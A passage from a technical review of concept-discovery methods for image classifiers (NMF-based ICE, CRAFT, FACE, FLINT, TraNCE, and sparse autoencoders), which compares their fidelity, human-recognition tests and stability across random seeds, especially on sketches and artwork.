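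NMF suits most convolutional classifiers because their layers set negative activations to zero. It combines concepts only by adding them, so they can't cancel each other out. It can also represent the wide and narrow patches of stripes, (8, 4) and (2, 1), with a single direction, (2, 1), and codes of 4 and 1, whereas grouping by plain distance separated them.

### NMF by hand

Take three invented crops from photographs of dogs, and a layer with only three detectors.

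| Crop | Fur | Dark spots | Green blades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Face against grass | 2 | 1 | 2 |

NMF programs usually alternate between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and finding the best dictionary for those codes. Suppose the program starts with the guesses (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The guesses are perpendicular, so a crop's best code for each guess is their dot product divided by the guess's squared length. For the face and the first guess, this is (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3. The first concept's codes for the three crops are 3, 0 and 1.5, and the second's are 0, 3 and 2. The rebuilt face is (3, 3, 0) instead of (4, 2, 0), and the squared error over all three crops is 2.5.

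The program now keeps the codes fixed and changes the dictionary. If the first row becomes (4/3, 2/3, 0), the face is reconstructed as 3 × (4/3, 2/3, 0) = (4, 2, 0). This is exactly right, as are the other two crops, so the error is zero. The first concept is the dog's face, the second is grass, and the third crop contains some of each.

K-means with two clusters would group the third crop with the grass, because its squared distance is 6 from the grass and 9 from the face. That assignment would leave out the face in the crop. PCA would also rebuild the crops perfectly, but its main direction has a positive weight for fur and a negative weight for green. This amounts to "face and no grass", which is hard to point to in a picture.

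NMF does not always have a unique solution. Suppose every crop mixes face and grass, as in (2, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1). A dictionary of face and grass rebuilds these crops perfectly, but so does a dictionary of the two mixtures. Adding crops with intermediate mixtures doesn't help. The problem arises when no crop shows a concept on its own, which is probably common in thumbnails, where a crop large enough to recognise usually contains both object and background.

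### ICE: decomposing every position in a layer

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced ACE's segments and clusters with a decomposition of this kind. (They are a different group from the developers of LPIPS.) Their method, ICE, works as follows:

1. It passes the training images of one class through the network and records the last convolutional layer's activations.
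2. It treats each position in that layer as a separate row of *A*, so it needs no segments, grey filling or enlargement.
3. It runs NMF on the rows. Each concept then has a code at every position, which gives a heat map of where the concept occurs.
4. It illustrates each concept with the images that have the highest average codes, and highlights the relevant areas.
5. It calculates how much each concept adds to the class score.

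The last step is exact for networks such as ResNet50 because, after this layer, they only average over positions and take a weighted sum. The score is therefore the sum of each concept's average code times a fixed weight, plus a constant and the contribution of whatever the decomposition failed to reconstruct. For earlier layers, ICE estimates the weights from derivatives, much as TCAV does.

"Invertible" means ICE can rebuild the activations from the codes and pass them through the rest of the network. Fidelity is how closely the resulting predictions match the original ones. Zhang and colleagues measured it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. PCA had the highest fidelity, followed closely by NMF, and clustering had the lowest.

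They then tested the concepts on 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region showed, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

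PCA had the best fidelity but the least recognisable concepts. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were about as confident as those who saw NMF's, so asking users whether they understood an explanation would not have revealed that PCA's concepts were harder to recognise. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The study clustered positions in the layer, not enlarged segments as ACE does, so it doesn't directly compare ICE with ACE.

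### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and a different importance score

CRAFT also uses NMF. Fel and colleagues start with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because using only correct classifications could hide the network's biases. CRAFT cuts random square crops from these images, averages each crop's activations over all positions and decomposes these averages. It can then find the codes for any new image by keeping the dictionary fixed.

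Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This objection seems to conflict with ICE's published description, in which all positions share one dictionary, although activations can carry some information about position.

CRAFT adds a way to split confusing concepts into sub-concepts. Late layers tend to merge different patterns that indicate the same class, so a concept found there may mix several of them. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for that concept and decomposes their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops from one class and asking which came from a different concept. When the crops showed sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% for 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' increase was not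 statistically significant.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, which depends on the effect of a very small change, with a measure based on large ones. It multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *M*<sub>i</sub>)] ÷ Var(*Y*)

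The numerator is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except concept *i*'s is held fixed. If *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂, the multipliers contribute variance in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. When concepts interact, each concept's index includes its interactions with other concepts. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

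The most demanding test was whether the explanations helped people predict the network's answers on new images. A utility of 1 means people who saw the explanations predicted as accurately as those who saw none.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heat-map method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

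In the first task, people given CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 91% to 97% of the answers, compared with 56% to 66% for people given no explanation. Unlike ACE, CRAFT shows where each concept occurs in an image, but it beat ACE on all three tasks even without showing these locations. In the fox task, however, people did worse with either method than with no explanation.

Fel and colleagues warn that NMF solutions may not be unique. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so CRAFT uses the alternating approximation, which can produce different solutions. They saw little variation between runs in their faithfulness tests but have no formal guarantee. They add that the method needs enough images of the class, which could be a problem where data is scarce.

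### FLINT: training a second network to find the concepts

FLINT, from *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, departs further from the common formula. A small extra network takes the outputs of one or more of the classifier's hidden layers and produces a short list of non-negative numbers. Each number comes from what Parekh and colleagues call an attribute function, which is meant to detect one concept. FLINT used 24 of these functions for QuickDraw and 36 for CIFAR-10. A weighted sum of the numbers then predicts the class, so an analyst can see how much each one contributed.

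FLINT trains the extra network towards four goals:

- **Output fidelity:** the prediction made from the attributes should match the classifier's.
- **Input reconstruction:** a decoder should be able to rebuild the image's pixels from the attributes.
- **Conciseness:** few attributes should be active for any one image.
- **Diversity:** different images should activate different attributes, so that a few do not do all the work.

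The last two goals use entropy, which is low when one attribute dominates and high when many are equally active. FLINT lowers the entropy of each image's attribute activations and raises the entropy of their average over a batch of images. It normally trains the classifier at the same time, but it can also explain an already trained classifier without changing it. Using FLINT this second way gives the fairer comparison with ACE, which produced poor results when Parekh and colleagues ran it on the same fixed classifiers.

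"A Framework to Learn with Interpretation" measured how often FLINT's prediction agreed with the fixed classifier's, and compared this agreement rate with that of VIBI, which selects informative patches of the image and predicts from those.

| Images | FLINT | VIBI |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 64.2% |
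| QuickDraw | 90.5% | 78.0% |

FLINT has an advantage in this comparison because it reads the classifier's hidden layers and VIBI does not. VIBI also selected only 20 patches of 4×4 pixels, which cover about 31% of a CIFAR-10 image and 41% of a QuickDraw one. The results show that a few dozen attributes can reproduce most of a small classifier's decisions, on drawings as well as photographs, but not that FLINT reaches those decisions in the same way. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness isn't guaranteed, because the two networks differ in their final part.

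High agreement can be a bad sign. Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT and the classifier together on QuickDraw and varied the layer used as FLINT's input. Agreement rose from 78% at the ninth convolutional layer to 96% at the sixteenth, but attributes taken from layers that close to the output most easily become copies of the class labels, which explain nothing.

A study with twenty participants tested FLINT's concepts on QuickDraw, with FLINT and the classifier trained together. Participants saw ten attributes, each with example drawings, enhanced versions that emphasised the detected pattern, and a written description. The researchers deliberately made four of the descriptions wrong. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time.

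This is the most direct evidence that people can recognise automatically discovered concepts in sketches, but it's limited. The researchers chose the ten attributes from 24 and wrote the descriptions themselves, and confirming a description is easier than thinking of one. At least 16 of the participants had studied computer science, electrical engineering, statistics or a similar field to master's level.

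When Parekh and colleagues dropped the goal of reconstructing the image's pixels, the attributes lost their consistent patterns. The measurements also failed to reflect this. The attributes remained concise and apparently still agreed well with the classifier, so the researchers could see the loss only by looking at the pictures. They add that reconstructing the image makes the patterns more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

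### FACE: matching the predictions as well as the activations

ICE and CRAFT choose their dictionaries to rebuild activations, but a small error in the rebuilt activations can change the prediction if it lies in a direction the classifier is sensitive to. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with photographs that a network had classified correctly. After CRAFT rebuilt the activations for photographs in the class "train", the network classified only 40% of them correctly.

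FACE therefore adds a second term to the NMF objective:

½‖*A* − *ZD*‖² + *λ* · KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*ZD*))

Here *h* is the rest of the network, including the step that turns class scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities computed from the rebuilt activations differ from the original probabilities, and is zero if they are identical. The weight *λ* sets how much this difference counts relative to rebuilding the activations accurately.

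Bhusal and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores to compare four methods on ten ImageNet classes and five classes from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly as concepts are added back in order of importance, and the deletion score is high if accuracy falls quickly as they are removed.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
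|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

FACE leads throughout, and ACE is well behind on insertion, though it slightly beats ICE on ImageNet deletion. It is less clear that the new term explains FACE's lead. In a separate test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the divergence was 0.302 at every tested value of the term's weight, *λ*, from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher at every larger value. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically zero, and Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ on ImageNet and COCO when they tested different dictionary sizes. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from how it solves the problem.

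Changing only the starting point raised FACE's deletion score for ImageNet's golf-ball class from 0.39 with a random start to 0.92 with one calculated from the activations. The calculated start also made the dictionary more stable across subsets of the data. The non-uniqueness of NMF is therefore a practical concern, even though Fel and colleagues saw little variation in their own runs.

The methods can also give different results about what a network uses. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the top concept for "grey hair" was hair according to CRAFT, the forehead according to ICE and facial features according to FACE. Bhusal and colleagues believe the network relies on the facial features. The deletion scores give some support for this, but FACE's margin over CRAFT on CelebA was small (0.635 to 0.604). The researchers did not test any concepts with people, and they say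 the new term's effect on human understanding is unexplored.

### TraNCE: a non-linear decomposition

The formula *A* ≈ *ZD* treats activations as weighted sums of concepts. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too simple for classes that look alike, such as dog breeds. It replaces the dictionary with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations at each position into a few numbers and then rebuilds them through several non-linear layers.

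Each method's "Faith" score is the average of its fidelity and a measure called "coherence", which compares the frequency patterns in two series of predictions, one from the network and one from the rebuilt activations. Coherence in this sense doesn't measure whether a concept's examples look alike to people.

TraNCE's gains over linear methods are tiny. Across two networks and four ImageNet classes (Australian kelpie, chihuahua, macaw and eagle), its Faith score ranged from 0.2 points below CRAFT's to 0.4 points above, and both methods scored at least 98%. ICE with PCA beat TraNCE for eagles on ResNet50. Differences this small don't establish that a valid decomposition should be non-linear, which Akpudo and colleagues say they have proved.

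Faith scores can miss problems with the concepts TraNCE finds. When TraNCE was set to find 32 concepts, only 15 to 24 were clearly distinct, depending on the class and network. The others were duplicates or hard to interpret, but this did not affect the Faith scores. Warping the images lowered the scores by less than five points, yet it could produce ambiguous concepts and misplaced examples. The TraNCE paper reports no test with people.

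### Fidelity and recognition

Unlike ACE, these methods don't need a similarity measure that matches human judgement. A decomposition can be faithful to a network that represents frogs and ponds in much the same way, and its fidelity can be measured without asking anyone what the concepts look like. But a person still has to look at the examples and recognise what they share, and for a mathematical reason, high fidelity doesn't guarantee that they can.

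If a dictionary's rows are mixed in a reversible way and the codes change to compensate, the product *ZD* stays exactly the same. For example, face and grass could become "face plus grass" and "face minus grass". The rebuilt activations, predictions and fidelity would be identical, but the concepts would be much harder to recognise. NMF rules out many such mixtures because it forbids negative numbers, which probably helps explain why people understood its concepts better than PCA's. It doesn't rule out all of them, as the crops with mixed content showed.

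Evidence that people recognise the concepts therefore has to come from people, and most of it concerns photographs.

| Method | Images used in tests | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | ImageNet, CUB birds | 157 participants, on both |
| CRAFT | ImageNet, huskies and wolves, leaves | Concept recognition and prediction of the network's answers |
| FLINT | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, QuickDraw, CUB birds | 20 participants, on QuickDraw only |
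| FACE | ImageNet, COCO, CelebA | None |
| TraNCE | ImageNet | None |

FLINT is the only one of the five methods whose developers tested it on thumbnails or drawings. The others would need changes before they could be used on such images. ICE decomposes the activations at each position in the last convolutional layer. ResNet50 would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to a single position there, so ICE could no longer separate the parts of an object. FACE uses crops 64 pixels wide, twice the width of a whole CIFAR-10 image.

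## Sparse autoencoders tested on sketches, artwork and unusual photographs

ICE and CRAFT fit a separate dictionary to each class, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns one dictionary of thousands of entries from a whole dataset. Researchers have tested some SAE dictionaries on drawings and artwork as well as photographs.

In papers on SAEs, a feature is a direction together with its code. A feature is a concept only if people can recognise what its examples share.

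### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a list of codes *z*, and the decoder turns the codes into an approximation of the activations, *x̂*. In the simplest version,

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Each row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> is a direction that determines how strongly one feature responds, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one entry in the dictionary. The two *b* terms are constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises

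*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the codes multiplied by a chosen weight *λ*, so every active feature adds to the loss.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations perfectly with codes of 3 and 4 for the first two directions, or with a code of 5 for the third. With *λ* = 0.5, the losses are 3.5 and 2.5, so training favours the single feature. But the penalty also makes codes too small. Reducing the code from 5 to 4.75 adds an error of 0.06 but cuts the penalty by 0.125.

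The TopK version avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and limiting the number of active features directly:

*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x*)

The SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. If the encoder's rows equal the three directions in the example, the values are 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the third feature, with its value unchanged at 5.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than the list of activations. The usual reason given is the superposition hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has dimensions by giving each pattern its own direction.

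Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that researchers can train SAEs in batches like any other network, which makes them suitable for hundreds of millions of activations. Unlike NMF, SAEs also accept negative activations. However, an SAE's directions can contain negative numbers, so its features can partly cancel each other out, which NMF features cannot do.

### Classifying drawings from the codes

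Olson and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet photographs, using one activation vector per image from the last layer, so each feature describes a whole image rather than part of it. They tried ReLU and TopK SAEs and a third kind that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The dictionaries had 8, 16 or 32 times as many features as the activation vector had entries.

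For each network, they trained one linear classifier on the raw activations and another on the SAE's codes, using labelled ImageNet photographs and the same training settings. They then tested both classifiers on other images of ImageNet's classes. The test sets included ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (10,000 newer photographs) and ImageNet-A (7,500 photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong).

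Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first from the raw activations and then from the codes. The SAEs had *λ* = 0.5 and a dictionary eight times as long as the list of activations.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.23 → 83.84 | 79.67 → 81.85 | 80.14 → 78.28 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.00 → 75.46 | 70.16 → 72.54 | 68.61 → 66.38 |
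| ImageNet-Sketch | 62.18 → 63.38 | 53.50 → 53.83 | 28.75 → 25.37 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.19 → 61.83 | 42.07 → 39.56 | 5.00 → 2.61 |
| ImageNet-R | 75.15 → 66.31 | 57.54 → 55.77 | 27.34 → 23.21 |

Olson and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to images unlike the training images. The features beat the raw activations in five of the twelve comparisons on such images, and in two of the six on drawings and artwork. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell for all three networks.

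The gains on sketches are also small. CLIP's gain of 0.33 points means it classified about 165 more of the 50,000 drawings correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by 2.18 points, so the gap between photographs and sketches widened from 26.2 to 28.0 points. The gap narrowed only for DINOv2, by about half a point.

The researchers attribute the ResNet's losses to its training on ImageNet alone, which they think left it with activations that do not generalise. For the other two networks, they speculate that fitting the SAE to ImageNet first makes the classes easier to separate. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers trained on raw activations.

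The gains seem to have come from sparsity and not just from the larger number of inputs. DINOv2's classifier used 12,288 codes instead of 1,536 activations, but when Olson and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty by setting *λ* to zero, accuracy was similar to that from raw activations.

They don't explain why DINOv2 lost almost nine points on ImageNet-R after gaining on sketches. Images of embroidery, tattoos and toys may activate directions that photographs rarely activate, so a dictionary fitted to photographs would omit those directions. Measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the activations of ImageNet-R images would test this. Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction errors on unfamiliar images, but used collections such as wildlife photographs and textures.

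Another possibility is that features respond to artwork too weakly to pass the ReLU step. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, skipping this step allowed even SAEs with a strong penalty to reach high accuracy, so the step can discard useful information.

### Why accuracy is weak evidence about meaning

A classifier adds up many weighted codes, so it can give the right answer even when individual features respond to the wrong things. Suppose a zebra score is twice the code for "stripes" plus the code for "grassland". A photograph of a zebra with codes of 2 and 2 scores 6. A pencil sketch of a zebra with codes of 3 and 0 also scores 6, so it is also classified correctly, even if much of its "stripes" code comes from hatching on the ground rather than the animal's stripes.

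Accuracy can also fall when features keep their meaning. In a painting of a zebra, every feature might respond to the right part of the animal but at a third of its usual strength, which could give another class the higher score. So neither the nine-point loss on ImageNet-R nor the gain on sketches establishes whether DINOv2's features kept their meaning.

Olson and colleagues did examine individual features in a different test. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy. Several classes, for example, belong to the category "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category containing all the classes that activated it. They then calculated the feature's coverage, which is the share of classes in that category that activated it. A feature that responds to every class of whale and to nothing else has a coverage of 1.

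Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random directions. Features in one late layer corresponded exactly to sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The 479 features are only about 0.1% of the total, but most useful features probably don't correspond to a WordNet category.

An analyst could repeat this test with drawings, because ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet. A feature that responds to all the whale classes in photographs should also respond to them in sketches. If it responds to sketches of every class, it is probably detecting pencil lines or blank paper.

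### ConceptScope on ImageNet-Sketch

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) comes closer to testing SAE features themselves, because it uses them to divide sketches into groups. Choi and Lim trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. CLIP splits an image into a grid of patches and produces a list of activations for each patch, so the SAE's features can show where in the image a pattern occurs.

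ConceptScope sorts the features for each class into three types. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle. Context concepts are all the others. Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in a class's training images, such as the beach in about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles.

To find the target concepts, Choi and Lim covered the region where a feature responded and measured how much this reduced CLIP's confidence in the class. They also covered everything except that region and measured how much confidence remained.

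They then divided both the ImageNet validation photographs and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than their average in the class's training photographs. They measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet-trained networks on each group. In both datasets, accuracy was highest when both kinds of concept were strong, followed by when only the target concepts were strong, then when only the bias concepts were strong, and was lowest when both were weak.

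The codes for sketches therefore help predict how other networks perform. If the target features responded to drawings at random, accuracy should have been similar in the groups with strong and weak target concepts. But a feature could also predict accuracy by responding to how detailed or realistic a drawing is.

Target concepts were strong in most of the sketches, meaning they exceeded the average for photographs. This may be because a sketched object often fills the frame, and ConceptScope averages each code over all the patches. Or the features may respond to something common in drawings. The same doubt applies to sketches with strong bias concepts, since a "beach" feature that is strong in a drawing of a turtle on blank paper is not detecting a beach.

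Choi and Lim checked individual features more directly on photographs. They matched features to labels in six datasets and measured how well each feature predicted its label. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true examples found. The average was 0.72, with 0.83 for objects but 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for facial emotions. They recommend refitting the SAE, or choosing a more suitable network, for images that differ substantially from ImageNet.

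### Whether a feature responds to the same thing in different images

A direct test would compare the images that most strongly activate the same feature in two datasets. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) does this for ImageNet and four collections of flowers, pets, food and everyday objects. The top images for one feature showed Christmas objects or styles. Another feature represented hockey or skating, and the food images that activated it most included one with a hockey game in the background and another with a game character on roller skates.

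The same feature barely responded to the flower and pet collections, where its strongest images had no clear connection with hockey. The paper concludes that a feature retrieves the same concept if the new dataset contains it, and otherwise responds weakly to images with no apparent link to it. This is encouraging, but it rests on examples from a few features, and nearly all the images were photographs. Some images in any dataset will activate a feature more strongly than the rest, so their codes need to be high in absolute terms before analysts can learn much about the feature from them.

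Another approach is to fit the dictionary to several styles at once. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used captioned web images and DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches. The features were interpretable for CLIP models trained on the web images, but poorly interpretable for models trained with ImageNet captions as the base dataset. The variety of the network's training images may therefore matter as much as the variety of the images used to fit the SAE. Fitting to several styles also doesn't guarantee that the styles will share features, since a dictionary could contain one entry for photographed dogs and another for drawn ones.

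Paired images, such as the bird, car and aircraft photographs that Rathore and colleagues turned into sketches, would allow a more precise test. An analyst could pass a photograph and its sketch through the network and compare each feature's codes patch by patch. A feature for beaks should respond at the same place in both, while a feature for feather texture might reasonably not respond to the sketch. The analyst could then show people a mixture of photographs and sketches that activate one feature, plus one image that does not, to test whether people see the same concept in the images that activate it.

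Any such test applies only to the network the SAE was fitted to. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE to CLIP and then trained CLIP further on a classification task. The variance in the activations that the SAE failed to explain rose from 22% before this training to 128% afterwards, which means that its reconstructions were less accurate than always guessing the mean activation. Only 19% of the original features remained in use.

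An existing dictionary may no longer apply after CLIP is adapted to sketches. When Morelli and colleagues penalised changes to CLIP's activations during training, the unexplained variance stayed at 23%, but a third of the features changed. They propose a stricter penalty that discourages the network from activating features that were inactive before.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

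Two SAEs trained on the same network and images can contain different features, because training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues fitted dictionaries to the same ImageNet activations four times, changing only the seed. They paired each direction in one dictionary with one direction in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. The table gives this average, called stability, for DINOv2 with 2,000 features.

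| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with a penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF (allows negative activations) | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF (builds directions from the data) | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret the average TopK score of 0.54 to mean that roughly half of the concepts recur when the seed changes and the other half are new. The average alone doesn't show this, because every direction could instead have a partner with a similarity of about 0.54. They do give an example of a feature that failed to recur, the second most important one for "rabbit" in one run, whose closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.58.

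Aggregate scores can hide this problem. Choi and Lim trained four SAEs with different seeds, and the average F1 score varied by only about 0.01. Each SAE may contain a feature that predicts a given label well, even if the feature differs between SAEs. Similarly, stable accuracy on sketches would not mean that the same features were responsible.

### Archetypal SAEs and a reply

Fel and colleagues' remedy is to prevent the dictionary from choosing arbitrary directions. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations:

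*D* = *WC*

The rows of *C* are 32,000 cluster centres found by running k-means on the activations. The weights in each row of *W* are non-negative and add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of the centres, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction so that it can rebuild activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

The researchers also tested whether the method finds known concepts. They made 12 sets of collages. Each set used a list of 9 to 20 objects, such as different gems, and each collage showed four of them. An SAE with one feature per object then had to represent each object separately. With DINOv2, the best feature for an object, at its best threshold, identified whether the object was present with 94% accuracy in the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% in the TopK SAE. On ordinary photographs, the relaxed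 version had features that responded to the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the dictionaries were highly stable because they were identical before training. Each one started as a copy of the same k-means centres, while ordinary SAEs started from different random directions.

Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. They used an example program that Fel and colleagues had released, which fits SAEs to DINOv2's activations on photographs of rabbits. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between paired directions, so lower values mean more repeatable results.

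| Dictionary | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared starting point was more repeatable than the archetypal SAE. Removing the archetypal SAE's constraint gave exactly the same result as the ordinary SAE, because without it the two are the same model with the same starting point.

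Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on activations from a small language model. The dictionaries became more alike during training, but more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million words or word fragments, the distance between runs was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

They also found a measurement problem. Activations often share a large average component, which makes directions near the data look similar even when they represent different things. For DINOv2, the average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.30, and subtracting the average activation reduced it to zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a correction for this, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the released code.

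The reply convincingly explains the stability, at least in the settings tested. A shared starting point makes results repeatable in the same weak sense as fixing the random images in TCAV. Two analysts will get the same features, but their agreement is no evidence that the network has those features. But Brzozowski and Chung used only one class of image and one set of training options, and they make no claim about the method's other benefits, so the results on collages still stand.

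### Removing a feature and its match

Two features with similar directions may not do the same thing, since they can respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared how matched features affect the network's output. Li subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the feature's match from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

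Li trained each SAE on 4,000 everyday photographs and compared the outputs on 500 others. The study covered DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network trained on images and text. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and compared every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Network and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four matches |
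|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Dictionary size seems to affect the pass rate. In a preliminary setting with DINOv2's layer 11 and 6,144 features, about 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% for the dictionary half that size. A larger dictionary may divide the same activations in more ways. The small number of training photographs may also have lowered the pass rates; Fel and colleagues used more than a million.

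Control experiments show the passes were not due to chance. Li matched the sampled features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Shuffling the matches among trained features also produced no passes in 4,608 pairs.

Li found that a cheaper measure predicted most of the results without running the later layers:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

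Here *c* is the similarity between the two directions, *ρ* is the similarity between the two features' codes across all image patches, and *r* is the overall strength of the second feature's codes relative to the first's. An error of 0.25 or less predicts a pass. For example, if *c* = 0.95, *ρ* = 0.9 and *r* = 1, the error is 0.29, which predicts a fail even though both similarities are high. This rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

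In the formula, only the codes change when the images change, while the directions stay fixed. Two features could therefore respond to the same patches in photographs but to different ones in sketches, so an analyst should recalculate *ρ* and *r* on sketches before treating the pair as equivalent there.

Li also tried to test whether matched features keep the same meaning, using outlines of labelled objects in the photographs. The attempt failed because only 3 to 65 of the 640 sampled features in each setting had at least half of their activation inside one category of object. The study therefore shows that some features have repeatable effects on the network, but not that people would give them the same name.

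*Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a different way to make features agree across seeds. Li describes the method as optimising the codes for each input, instead of computing them in one step with an encoder, and adding a constraint to the training. Its six vision test datasets cover objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions, but none is a collection of sketches.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

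A feature might look meaningful only because a dictionary with thousands of entries will contain some that match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare. Four kinds of SAE, each with a dictionary of the right size, all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

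If a dataset contains mostly photographs and a few drawings, patterns found only in drawings will be rare, and a sparse autoencoder may miss them even when it reconstructs the activations well overall.

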